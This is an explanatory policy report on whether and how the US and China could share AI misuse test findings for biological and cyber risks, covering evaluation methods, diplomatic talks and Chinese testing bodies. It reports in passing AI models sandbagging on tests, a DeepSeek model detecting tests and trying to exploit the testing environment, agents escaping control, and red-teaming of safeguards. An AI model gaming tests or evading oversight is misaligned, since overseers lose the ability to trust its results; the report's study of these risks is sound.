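# Sharing biological and cyber misuse assessment findings between the United States and China

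## What does a misuse assessment find out?

A misuse assessment tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help a person cause serious harm, for instance by building a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. AI companies run these tests before they release a model. Governments run them too. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, Britain has the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and China has its own testing bodies. A finding is anything a test produces, from a one-line verdict to the full record of what the model wrote.

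The United States and China have good reasons to share their findings with each other. They build most of the world's leading models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the American share of notable models in 2024 at 64.5% and the Chinese share at 24.2%. Companies often deploy a model outside the country where it was built, and any harm may occur in a third country. But the two governments are rivals, and a tester who shares a finding may be informing a competitor or, if the details spread, a criminal. How serious either risk is depends on the kind of finding and how detailed it is.

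Testers also need shared terms to compare findings. The glossary in the report by Bengio and colleagues is probably the closest thing to a common vocabulary. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, and China is among the countries that nominated members of its advisory panel, though the printed list of those countries does not include the United States.

### Capability, uplift and safeguards

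Testers measure what a model can do, how much it helps a person, and whether its safeguards hold.

A capability test examines only the model. In biology, it is often a long list of questions. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes how UK AISI asks a model hundreds of questions and scores the answers automatically. The scores can overstate a model's ability, because it may pick the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut or may have met the questions in its training data. Cyber tests range from capture-the-flag exercises, which are puzzles about breaking into a system to find something hidden there, to cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where the model has to carry out a whole attack. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted that most cyber tests still covered isolated skills, and that success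 at analysing a program's source code does not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see.

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other tools, such as a search engine. To measure it, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give one group the model and the other only the internet, and compare how well they do the same task. In biology, researchers can't use the real task, and even studying it may breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. They therefore often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Any uplift figure from such a study depends on a guess about how far skill at the harmless task carries over to the dangerous one.

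A single yes or no also leaves out much of what an uplift study can show. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for measuring success at several points in the laboratory procedure and recording how the volunteers used the model. A pass rate alone would not have shown that the model badly confused volunteers in that experiment by giving them false details about the laboratory equipment.

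Two testers who both report "low uplift" may have measured quite different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how leading organisations' definitions of the term conflict. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. UK AISI uses the word for the help a bad actor could get with a harmful task in the real world. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and when it does, it means a change in performance from one version of a model to the next.

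A safeguard test measures the protections around the model. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes misuse safeguards as technical measures developers use to stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. Examples include filtering inputs and outputs and training the model to refuse. Testers red-team these safeguards by playing the attacker and looking for a way past them. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research centre GovAI, the field has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how one model's safeguards compare with another's.

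A model can score low because it lacks a dangerous capability or because its safeguards block the request, so the two need separate measurements. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns about reports that cover a model only with its safeguards on. Such reports make the model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody gets around the safeguards. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, so the relevant capability score is the one measured without them.

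### Why the same model scores differently under different testers

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that a tester uses to get the best performance a model is capable of. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main techniques. A tester can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, or pick the best of many answers it generates. A tester can also build a scaffold, which is software that runs the model through repeated rounds of work, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. UK AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance by the same amount as using five to twenty times the computing power in training.

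*Why benchmarking is hard*, by the independent research organisation Epoch AI, concludes that differences in set-up and in access to the model make any two scores on the same test hard to compare. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch found changing only the scaffold moved one model's score on a software engineering test by up to 15 percentage points. Scores varied even more depending on which company testers used to access the model.

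The error from weak elicitation is always an underestimate of the model's capabilities. Bengio and colleagues point to cases in which outside groups reportedly used scaffolding to reveal greater cyber capabilities than pre-release tests had measured. They also describe "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that doesn't explain how the capability was elicited as merely a claim about a testing configuration.

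Suppose an American and a Chinese tester put the same questions to the same model, and the first reports a score of 40% and the second 55%. The second tester may have built a better scaffold, allowed more attempts or reached the model through a different company. To find out why the scores differ, the testers would have to tell each other how they elicited the answers, which is among the more sensitive information a tester has.

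The right amount of elicitation depends on the attacker being considered. UK AISI matches its effort to that attacker, since a skilled and well-funded team can do more with a model than a lone novice can. Testers therefore need a threat taxonomy, an agreed list of kinds of attacker, target and harmful step, before they can say what a score measures.

### Six layers of detail

Two hypothetical tests of one hypothetical model show how testers reach a finding. For the biological test, specialists write 300 questions about general laboratory work, 75 in each of four categories. The testers decide in advance that if the model scores above the average for practising biologists, they can no longer rule out that it could seriously help a novice. For the cyber test, the model tries ten times to attack a simulated company network. The attack has 20 steps, five in each of four stages, and the threshold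 is completing all 20 in one attempt without human help.

| Layer | Biological test | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a threshold | The testers cannot rule out serious help to a novice | The model can complete the attack without human help |
| Aggregate score | 61% correct; biologists averaged 55% | 13 of 20 steps on average; all 20 in two attempts out of ten |
| Score by category | Reading the literature 78%, planning 66%, interpreting results 58%, fixing failed experiments 42% | Average steps out of five: getting in 4.5, moving between machines 3.5, reaching the data 3, avoiding detection 2 |
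| Description of the method | Safeguards off, web search allowed, best of five answers kept, biologists checked a sample of the grading | Safeguards off, scaffold with a command line, fixed time limit for each attempt |
| Test questions | All 300 questions with the answer key | The layout of the network, its planted weaknesses and the route through them |
| Full transcripts | Every answer the model gave, including good advice on the hardest problems | Every command in all ten attempts, including two complete attacks |

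The verdict is short but easy to misread. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a threshold in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) as the point at which a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Reaching it does not prove that the model can help build a weapon. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices from their test results, which is a weaker claim than having found such help. For this reason McCaslin and colleagues want every report to state which results would rule a capability in and which would rule it out.

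The lower layers can change how a reader interprets the upper ones. The invented model beats the biologists on the aggregate score, but the category scores show that it does so on reading and planning and is much weaker at rescuing an experiment that has gone wrong, so a specialist might well dispute the verdict. The description of the method shows that the testers kept the best of the model's five answers to each question. If the biologists had only one try at each, the comparison was not quite fair. A recipient who gets only the verdict can't check for either problem.

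Developers have already begun to sort findings by who may see them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three tiers for biological tests:

- The public gets high-level findings and methods, the limits of the study and harmless example tasks.
- Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, also get detailed methods and analysis, fully specified threat models and some account of the elicitation.
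- Specific weaknesses of a model, training data and private test sets stay with the few people who need them to make decisions.

In the invented case, the verdict and the aggregate score would normally be public and the 300 questions private. The description of the method would fall partly in each of the first two tiers. Transcripts are not listed separately, but any part that shows how to exploit the model would belong in the most private tier. Many of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted to publish information about elicitation, but they did not reach a consensus.

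The right tier can also depend on the result. If a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum's scheme allows researchers to publish little more than the overall level of risk, while some experts want extra openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability. This is a sensible precaution, but a reader who knows the rule and sees a developer's detailed reports shrink to one line can guess that the model has crossed a threshold.

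*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with chosen outside organisations, including national AI safety institutes. McCaslin and colleagues propose building on this by having developers leave sensitive details out of their public reports, show them to an independent body, and publish that body's statement alongside the results.

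### Harm through third parties and insight for the rival

A US or Chinese sender who passes a layer to the other country runs two risks. One is an information hazard, the risk that true information will spread and let someone cause harm. Even if the recipient intends no harm, a leak or a careless publication can put the material in front of a terrorist or a criminal. The other risk is capability insight, which is what a rival learns about how strong the sender's models are or how the sender made them strong. This risk exists even if nothing leaks, because the recipient is the rival.

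The two risks do not rise together from the top layer to the bottom. Knowing that a model completed 13 steps out of 20 would not help anyone attack a network, but if the model is an unreleased American one, a Chinese laboratory could learn from that number how far its competitor has got. Specialists wrote the answer key to the biological questions without the model's help, so it reveals almost nothing about the model, but it could be useful to someone with bad intentions.

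Sharing elicitation methods can be dangerous because a good scaffold helps criminals get more out of a model and helps rivals improve their own models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to just testing for them, could be sensitive to share.

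Whose model was tested matters as much as the layer. Chinese testers can learn little about American models from a transcript of an attack by a Chinese open-weight model, though they may learn something about the American testers' technique. A criminal would find that transcript just as useful as one from an American model. The two risks also call for different redactions. Deleting the model's name may protect the sender's lead but doesn't make the attack harder to copy. Removing the working commands does make it harder to copy, but can still leave enough of the model's reasoning for a rival to judge how good the model is.

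The Forum's three tiers mainly address the information hazard, with some allowance for trade secrets. They divide recipients into the public, the trusted and a very small group, and a Chinese government tester does not fit comfortably into any of these. The tester may want the detail for the same protective reasons as an American agency, but may also work for a government that wants to overtake the sender.

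## What have the two governments agreed to exchange?

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to warn each other about AI incidents. The US also expects the two governments to compare how they test models. Neither has publicly promised to share any assessment findings with the other.

### Alerts, practices and findings

In an incident alert, one government tells the other that something has gone wrong, such as an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) breaking into a hospital's network. In an exchange of testing practice, testers compare how they set a threshold, how they check the grading, and how long they let a model try. They can do this without naming a model. In an exchange of findings, one side tells the other how a particular model did, for instance that it completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts.

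These can overlap. Testers who compare their practice in enough detail will eventually get to elicitation, which they may want to keep private. An alert can also contain a finding. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If they had broken into a Chinese company instead, and the United States had promptly alerted Beijing, Beijing would have learned something about what American models can do.

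### Geneva and Beijing

The two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the meeting's poor result on mismatched delegations. By their account, the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade.

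Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives a similar account of who led each side but disagrees about how technical the Americans were. It describes the channel as the work of generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff, with no institution behind it that could evaluate advanced models. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right, both sides can fix the problem by sending better-matched teams, but if Asia Society is right, neither government has the right team to send. CAISI can test models but can't decide whether a company may release one, and the American agencies with more authority know less about testing. China has no agency with a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

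The Geneva talks led to one understanding. In Lima later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, and the two governments held no further formal talks on AI risks for about two years.

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping such models away from nonstate actors, such as terrorists and criminals. On 19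 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue.

The protocol was known only from Bessent's description. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on the summit, the official Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Asia Society noted some weeks later that Washington had still not issued a statement of its own.

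Bessent's wording also concerned access to models, which is separate from testing them. Taken literally, it would be awkward for China, because almost all Chinese models are open-weight and nonstate actors can download them. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure on this point as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry.

### The September agreement

Bessent had said the talks might begin within four to eight weeks. They began in September, about four months after the summit, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the first dialogue on AI took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news outlet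 UDN.

Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 and 26 September each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's account of a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's account of a "China-US AI Dialogue" to "exchange views" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting also due by November, and a channel for "AI incidents".

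The two accounts differ mainly in what they call the technology. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese foreign ministry did not confirm this. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the ministry's reply that China "respects the US side's wording", and Chinese officials have continued to write "artificial intelligence".

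Neither government has publicly said what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that they have not said who would staff the channel or what the recipient of an alert should do. A government could choose to present some findings while exchanging views on risks, but neither account requires it to.

Soon after the summit, Bessent said future discussions could cover agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to nonstate actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He was talking about protocols for responding to such threats, and did not say that either side would tell the other which models had those capabilities.

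Chinese officials have asked for something closer to common rules. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republishes a piece by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, which draws on people close to the Chinese negotiators. It lists three directions for November:

- The two sides would discuss how to classify and grade AI risks, starting with what makes a risk "major".
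- They would settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it does not.
- They would place AI governance in a wider framework in which more countries have a voice.

The first would matter most to testers, because two governments that agreed on what counts as a major risk would have part of a threat taxonomy and could interpret each other's conclusions. But the piece's main example is models escaping control, and a taxonomy built around that would leave out much of the harm a person could do with a model that follows instructions.

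Other Chinese officials stressed the third. Guo said on 28 September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" as well as guard against risks, Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's statement at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

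### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent made the clearest official statement about testing on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also expected the two sides to compare ways of keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents separately.

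This covers testing practice, not findings, and is only what one side expects. EconoTimes points out that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing as an area of work. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) gave Chinese readers a slightly firmer version of the speech. It translates the phrase as exchanging *guifan*, meaning norms or specifications, for testing large models. A norm sounds more like something both sides should follow than a best practice does, since a tester may copy or ignore a best practice. According to ifeng, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, who spoke at the same dinner, called for wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture but did not take up the offer on testing.

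Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported a much more general statement from Xi, who told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

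None of these remarks concerns testing. The Shenzhen outcome is closer to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons than to the exchange Bessent had described nine days earlier. In the same CNBC interview, covered in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That view gives him reason to want Chinese findings but also to withhold American ones.

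It is not clear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade consultations. But on 17 November EconoTimes wrote that the governments had announced no separate date, and a week later a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) gave the date only as November. HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026), a review of US-China relations dated 1 December, covers tariffs, chip controls and congressional hearings since Shenzhen but does not mention AI talks. Without a confirmed list of participants or a result, the November round can't be counted as evidence that testers have exchanged anything.

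The two presidents have another chance to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. HK01 expects Xi to attend and describes new American tariff proposals as a way for Trump to gain leverage beforehand. Neither HK01 nor The Straits Times lists AI on the agenda for that meeting.

| Statement | Incident alerts | Testing practice | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent after the Beijing summit, May 2026 | Not mentioned | "Best practices", but for keeping models from nonstate actors | Not mentioned |
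| White House, September 2026 | Agreed, with "incident" undefined | Not named; could come under risks and benefits | Not mentioned |
| Chinese foreign ministry, September 2026 | Agreed, with "incident" undefined | Not named; could come under risks and benefits | Not mentioned |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026 | Included, for serious incidents | Expected by the US side | Not mentioned |
| Reported remarks on Shenzhen, 19–20 November 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

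### What the dialogue should cover

Analysts disagree about how much the two governments should try to agree on. MacCarthy and Schonander, who want the least, propose regular meetings where technical experts from government agencies would share information and research on cyberattacks, on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and on failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Testing protocols and red teaming before release would be central. Neither side would make concessions in return for information, and red lines would have to wait until the meetings had restored some trust.

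Under the proposed "parallel" approach, a term borrowed from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, each government would adopt a test or safeguard because it thinks the measure is worth having, and would tell the other about it. The proposal cites as precedent the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which neither side made its own restraint depend on the other's.

They would exclude export controls, limits on open-weight models and Chinese access to American models from the discussions. A US order in June 2026 restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and by mid-July the government had lifted the restriction on only one.

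The advantage of the parallel approach for sharing findings is that each government decides what is safe to share, and no bargain requires it to share more. The weakness is that a government can listen to the other and offer very little itself. MacCarthy and Schonander include "evaluations" among the things the two sides would share, but they don't say whether they mean the results or only the methods.

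Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, has proposed a broader "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by nonstate actors. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote the proposal, think it is more than the next phase can deliver. Triolo told VOA that for an alert system, each government would first have to make its own big AI companies report serious incidents, then the two would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and technical staff would have to run the channel. A red line on what a model can do would probably create a need for findings too, because somebody has to measure whether the model has crossed it.

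Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, makes the most ambitious proposal. In the passage MacCarthy and Schonander quote, he wants the talks to aim for agreements that would put some constraints on China's development of AI and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He also wants Washington to tighten export controls to keep the largest possible lead, and he sees no contradiction as long as the talks stick to safety. Mutual constraints would demand the most from testers, since neither side is likely to accept a limit it can't check, and checking would take far more than a general conversation about methods. McGuire seems to expect little soon, and said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

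Chinese scholars' views cover much of the same range, and the newsletter article on the Beijing summit summarises several of them. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University takes a position closer to Triolo's. He would build on the nuclear statement by bringing in other nuclear powers and developing detailed methods for assessing and controlling risk, with red lines both sides can accept. His wider agenda includes misuse by terrorists.

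His Tsinghua colleague Xiao Qian thinks a sweeping framework is unrealistic and prefers narrow work on shared dangers, including the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to nonstate actors. She suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises based on imagined incidents, and talks on terms and risk frameworks. Experts have already done some work on terms and risk frameworks in unofficial Track II meetings. Nearly all of her proposals are compatible with MacCarthy and Schonander's views.

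Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging evaluation methods and red-teaming experience, but only if the exchange is reciprocal, a condition the American proposals mostly lack. She says China would not accept being "folded passively" into assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone. This could be a problem for any exchange of findings. If CAISI sent a score based on its own test and threshold, Chinese officials might see it as an American standard, even if CAISI meant it as a helpful warning. Agreeing on the test first would help, but would require negotiation.

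The choice of subject may matter as much as the form of the talks. Asia Society considers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks perhaps the easiest place to start a technical exchange, because neither government wants third parties to get these capabilities. It considers cyber especially sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure and the American complaint that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models.

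Even a modest exchange needs the right people, and the choice of forum could cause trouble. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted export controls kept separate from the dialogue, but the first round took place inside the trade consultations, under He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, who also negotiate tariffs. Both have the political authority that was missing from the 2024 Geneva talks on AI. Triolo argues that senior officials help only if both sides also bring technical expertise, and neither government has said publicly that its model testers will take part.

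## Who tests for these dangers in China, and what do they publish?

Several Chinese organisations test AI models for biological and cyber dangers, and some also publish results on American models. None has a mandate like that of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI assesses both American and "adversary" AI systems and is the industry's main contact in the US government for testing. An American tester who wanted to exchange findings with China would first have to work out whom to approach.

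### The testing bodies

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, does the work that most resembles CAISI's. Its researchers helped write a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models, and they publish technical reports that assess recent models against it.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, co-wrote the framework with the laboratory. Brian Tse, a former affiliate of GovAI, founded it, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Concordia has written reports with the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and publishes in English, so foreign testers would probably find it the easiest Chinese body to work with. But developers pay it for some of its tests, and it can't make commitments for the Chinese government.

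The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, is much closer to the state. In April 2024 it launched a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. The newsletter ChinAI reviewed three Chinese safety evaluations and found that CAICT updated its evaluation most regularly. One reason, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, is that CAICT works with an industry alliance that gets companies to take part.

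The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network that researchers from Tsinghua University and other institutions launched in February 2025, though its name suggests a counterpart to CAISI. Its members include CAICT and a second body with direct government ties, and China Focus cites the Carnegie Endowment's description of it as a "loose coalition". If an American sent the association a finding, it would go to one or more of the members, and the sender might not know which.

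Smaller groups also test models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of frontier risk tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Most of the team also work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In October 2026, the Beijing company Fangcun AI ran 34 tests on a DeepSeek model without money or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Fangcun tested whether the model would overstep its instructions, evade human oversight or manipulate people. These tests are useful for studying loss of control, but they reveal little about how much the model would help someone carry out an attack.

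### What the tests found

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia use two kinds of threshold. A red line is an outcome they consider unacceptable. A yellow line is an early warning that a developer should strengthen its safety and security measures.

The laboratory's first technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks. No model crossed a red line in any of them, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), has more complex cyber scenarios but covers only five risks and leaves out biology. The laboratory may have stopped running biological tests, or may have had nothing new to publish from them.

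Concordia's monitoring platform follows models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. The first report came out in 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that its risk index rose 31% for cyber and 38% for biology. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families consistently scored as low risk. They were among the most capable models in the world at the time, so the index must weight safeguards heavily.

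Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July 2026. By August, the risk indices had risen "severalfold" and multiple models had crossed a key threshold, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Some of that rise may come from changes to the platform, so comparing the new figures directly with those from 2025 is risky.

The fullest account of a single Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek paid for the assessment but had no power to change or block the findings. Concordia tested the model with and without guardrails, meaning extra protections around it, and compared it with its predecessor, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The main results for misuse were:

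- The model can help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- It beats human baselines on some biological tests and may make it easier to get the knowledge for certain dual-use tasks, such as working out why a laboratory procedure has failed.
- When the testers deliberately tried to get around its safeguards and adapted their attacks as they went, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

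Concordia found that DeepSeek's model trailed both the best proprietary model and the best open-weight model in dangerous capabilities on all five risks it tested. GPT 5.6 Sol was the only proprietary model in the comparison, so a Chinese tester has in effect publicly ranked an American model as more dangerous in raw ability than a Chinese one. This is consistent with the GPT models' low risk scores on the monitoring platform, because a model can be both more capable and better protected. The comparison also shows that Chinese testers can learn a fair amount about a commercial American model without help from the American government.

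These results warrant caution, partly because Concordia had only black-box access. Its testers could send the model requests and read the answers, but could not examine or change its parameters. They could see how the model behaved without guardrails, but not what it would do after an attacker had retrained it, which is one of the main worries about open-weight models. The model also often detected that it was being tested, at least on some well-known benchmarks. It sometimes tried to search for the answers or exploit weaknesses in the testing environment, although it rarely found an exact shortcut.

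### What the developers publish

Chinese AI developers publish few safety test results. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found a published safety result for 31 of them, and only nine had one by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

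The percentage may overstate how secretive Chinese developers are compared with others, because it covers releases going back to 2021, when few developers anywhere tested for these dangers. SemiAnalysis also gave no matching figure for American companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades for safety practices to DeepSeek, xAI in the United States and Mistral in Europe. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published safety reports for some of their major models, and it is hard to find anything similar from Alibaba or Moonshot.

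Concordia's DeepSeek assessment covers all three kinds of risk, but it came out three months after the model, when SemiAnalysis had already finished its count. Other companies have also hired outside testers. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* mentions that Fangcun and an Israeli-American company called Alice reviewed Tencent's Hy4 model, and that Concordia worked with Z.ai in September on the risks of Z.ai's open-weight models. If this continues, an American tester may learn more about Chinese models from the outside testers than from the developers.

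### Different thresholds and partly shared tests

Chinese and American conclusions can seem to disagree more than they do. When an American company says it can't rule out that its model would give a novice serious help, that finding is closer to the Shanghai framework's yellow line than to its red line. A Chinese tester could therefore correctly report that a model had crossed no red line while an American tester correctly reported that the same model had crossed a threshold.

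In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) keep the red and yellow lines from the second version of the Shanghai framework but argue that developers should react to lower levels of capability before they release a model's weights, because a company can't monitor or recall a model that people have already downloaded. They say developers should consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it would let them do, and how well society could cope. Two models with the same biological score could therefore get different verdicts if only one is open-weight.

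Tse and colleagues also expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. American developers' biological thresholds, by contrast, often concern novices. The two sides would need to settle this difference before they could agree on a threat taxonomy.

Shared subjects are easier to find than shared tests. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that CAISI has used Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises. In biology, SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in connection with its virology test, VCT. Concordia's biological tests of DeepSeek cover laboratory troubleshooting and the interpretation of DNA and protein sequences, but its public summary does not name the question sets.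 The summary does name Agentic-Misalignment, a test Anthropic developed, but that test covers loss of control. A list of the exact test versions each side uses would be easy to exchange first, because it would contain no test questions or scores.

### The government's own framework

The Chinese government has a separate document with a similar name, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0, from September 2025, warns that terrorists and extremists could use AI to get the knowledge and skills to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warns that AI makes cyberattacks easier, for instance by automating the search for vulnerabilities.

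Two organisations under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, released the framework. One of them, TC260, writes many of China's technical AI standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the framework is not binding but may preview future standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the CAC has used TC260's updates to keep its influence without rushing into new binding laws.

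Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the level depends on how people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. A biological or cyber score would be relevant to only one of these factors, so a tester couldn't work out the level from the score without knowing the other two.

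The framework's warnings have been slow to reach the standards that companies follow. China's first national standards on AI security addressed current harms but not emerging frontier risks, according to Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China* (issue #21). Later guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly (issue #23).

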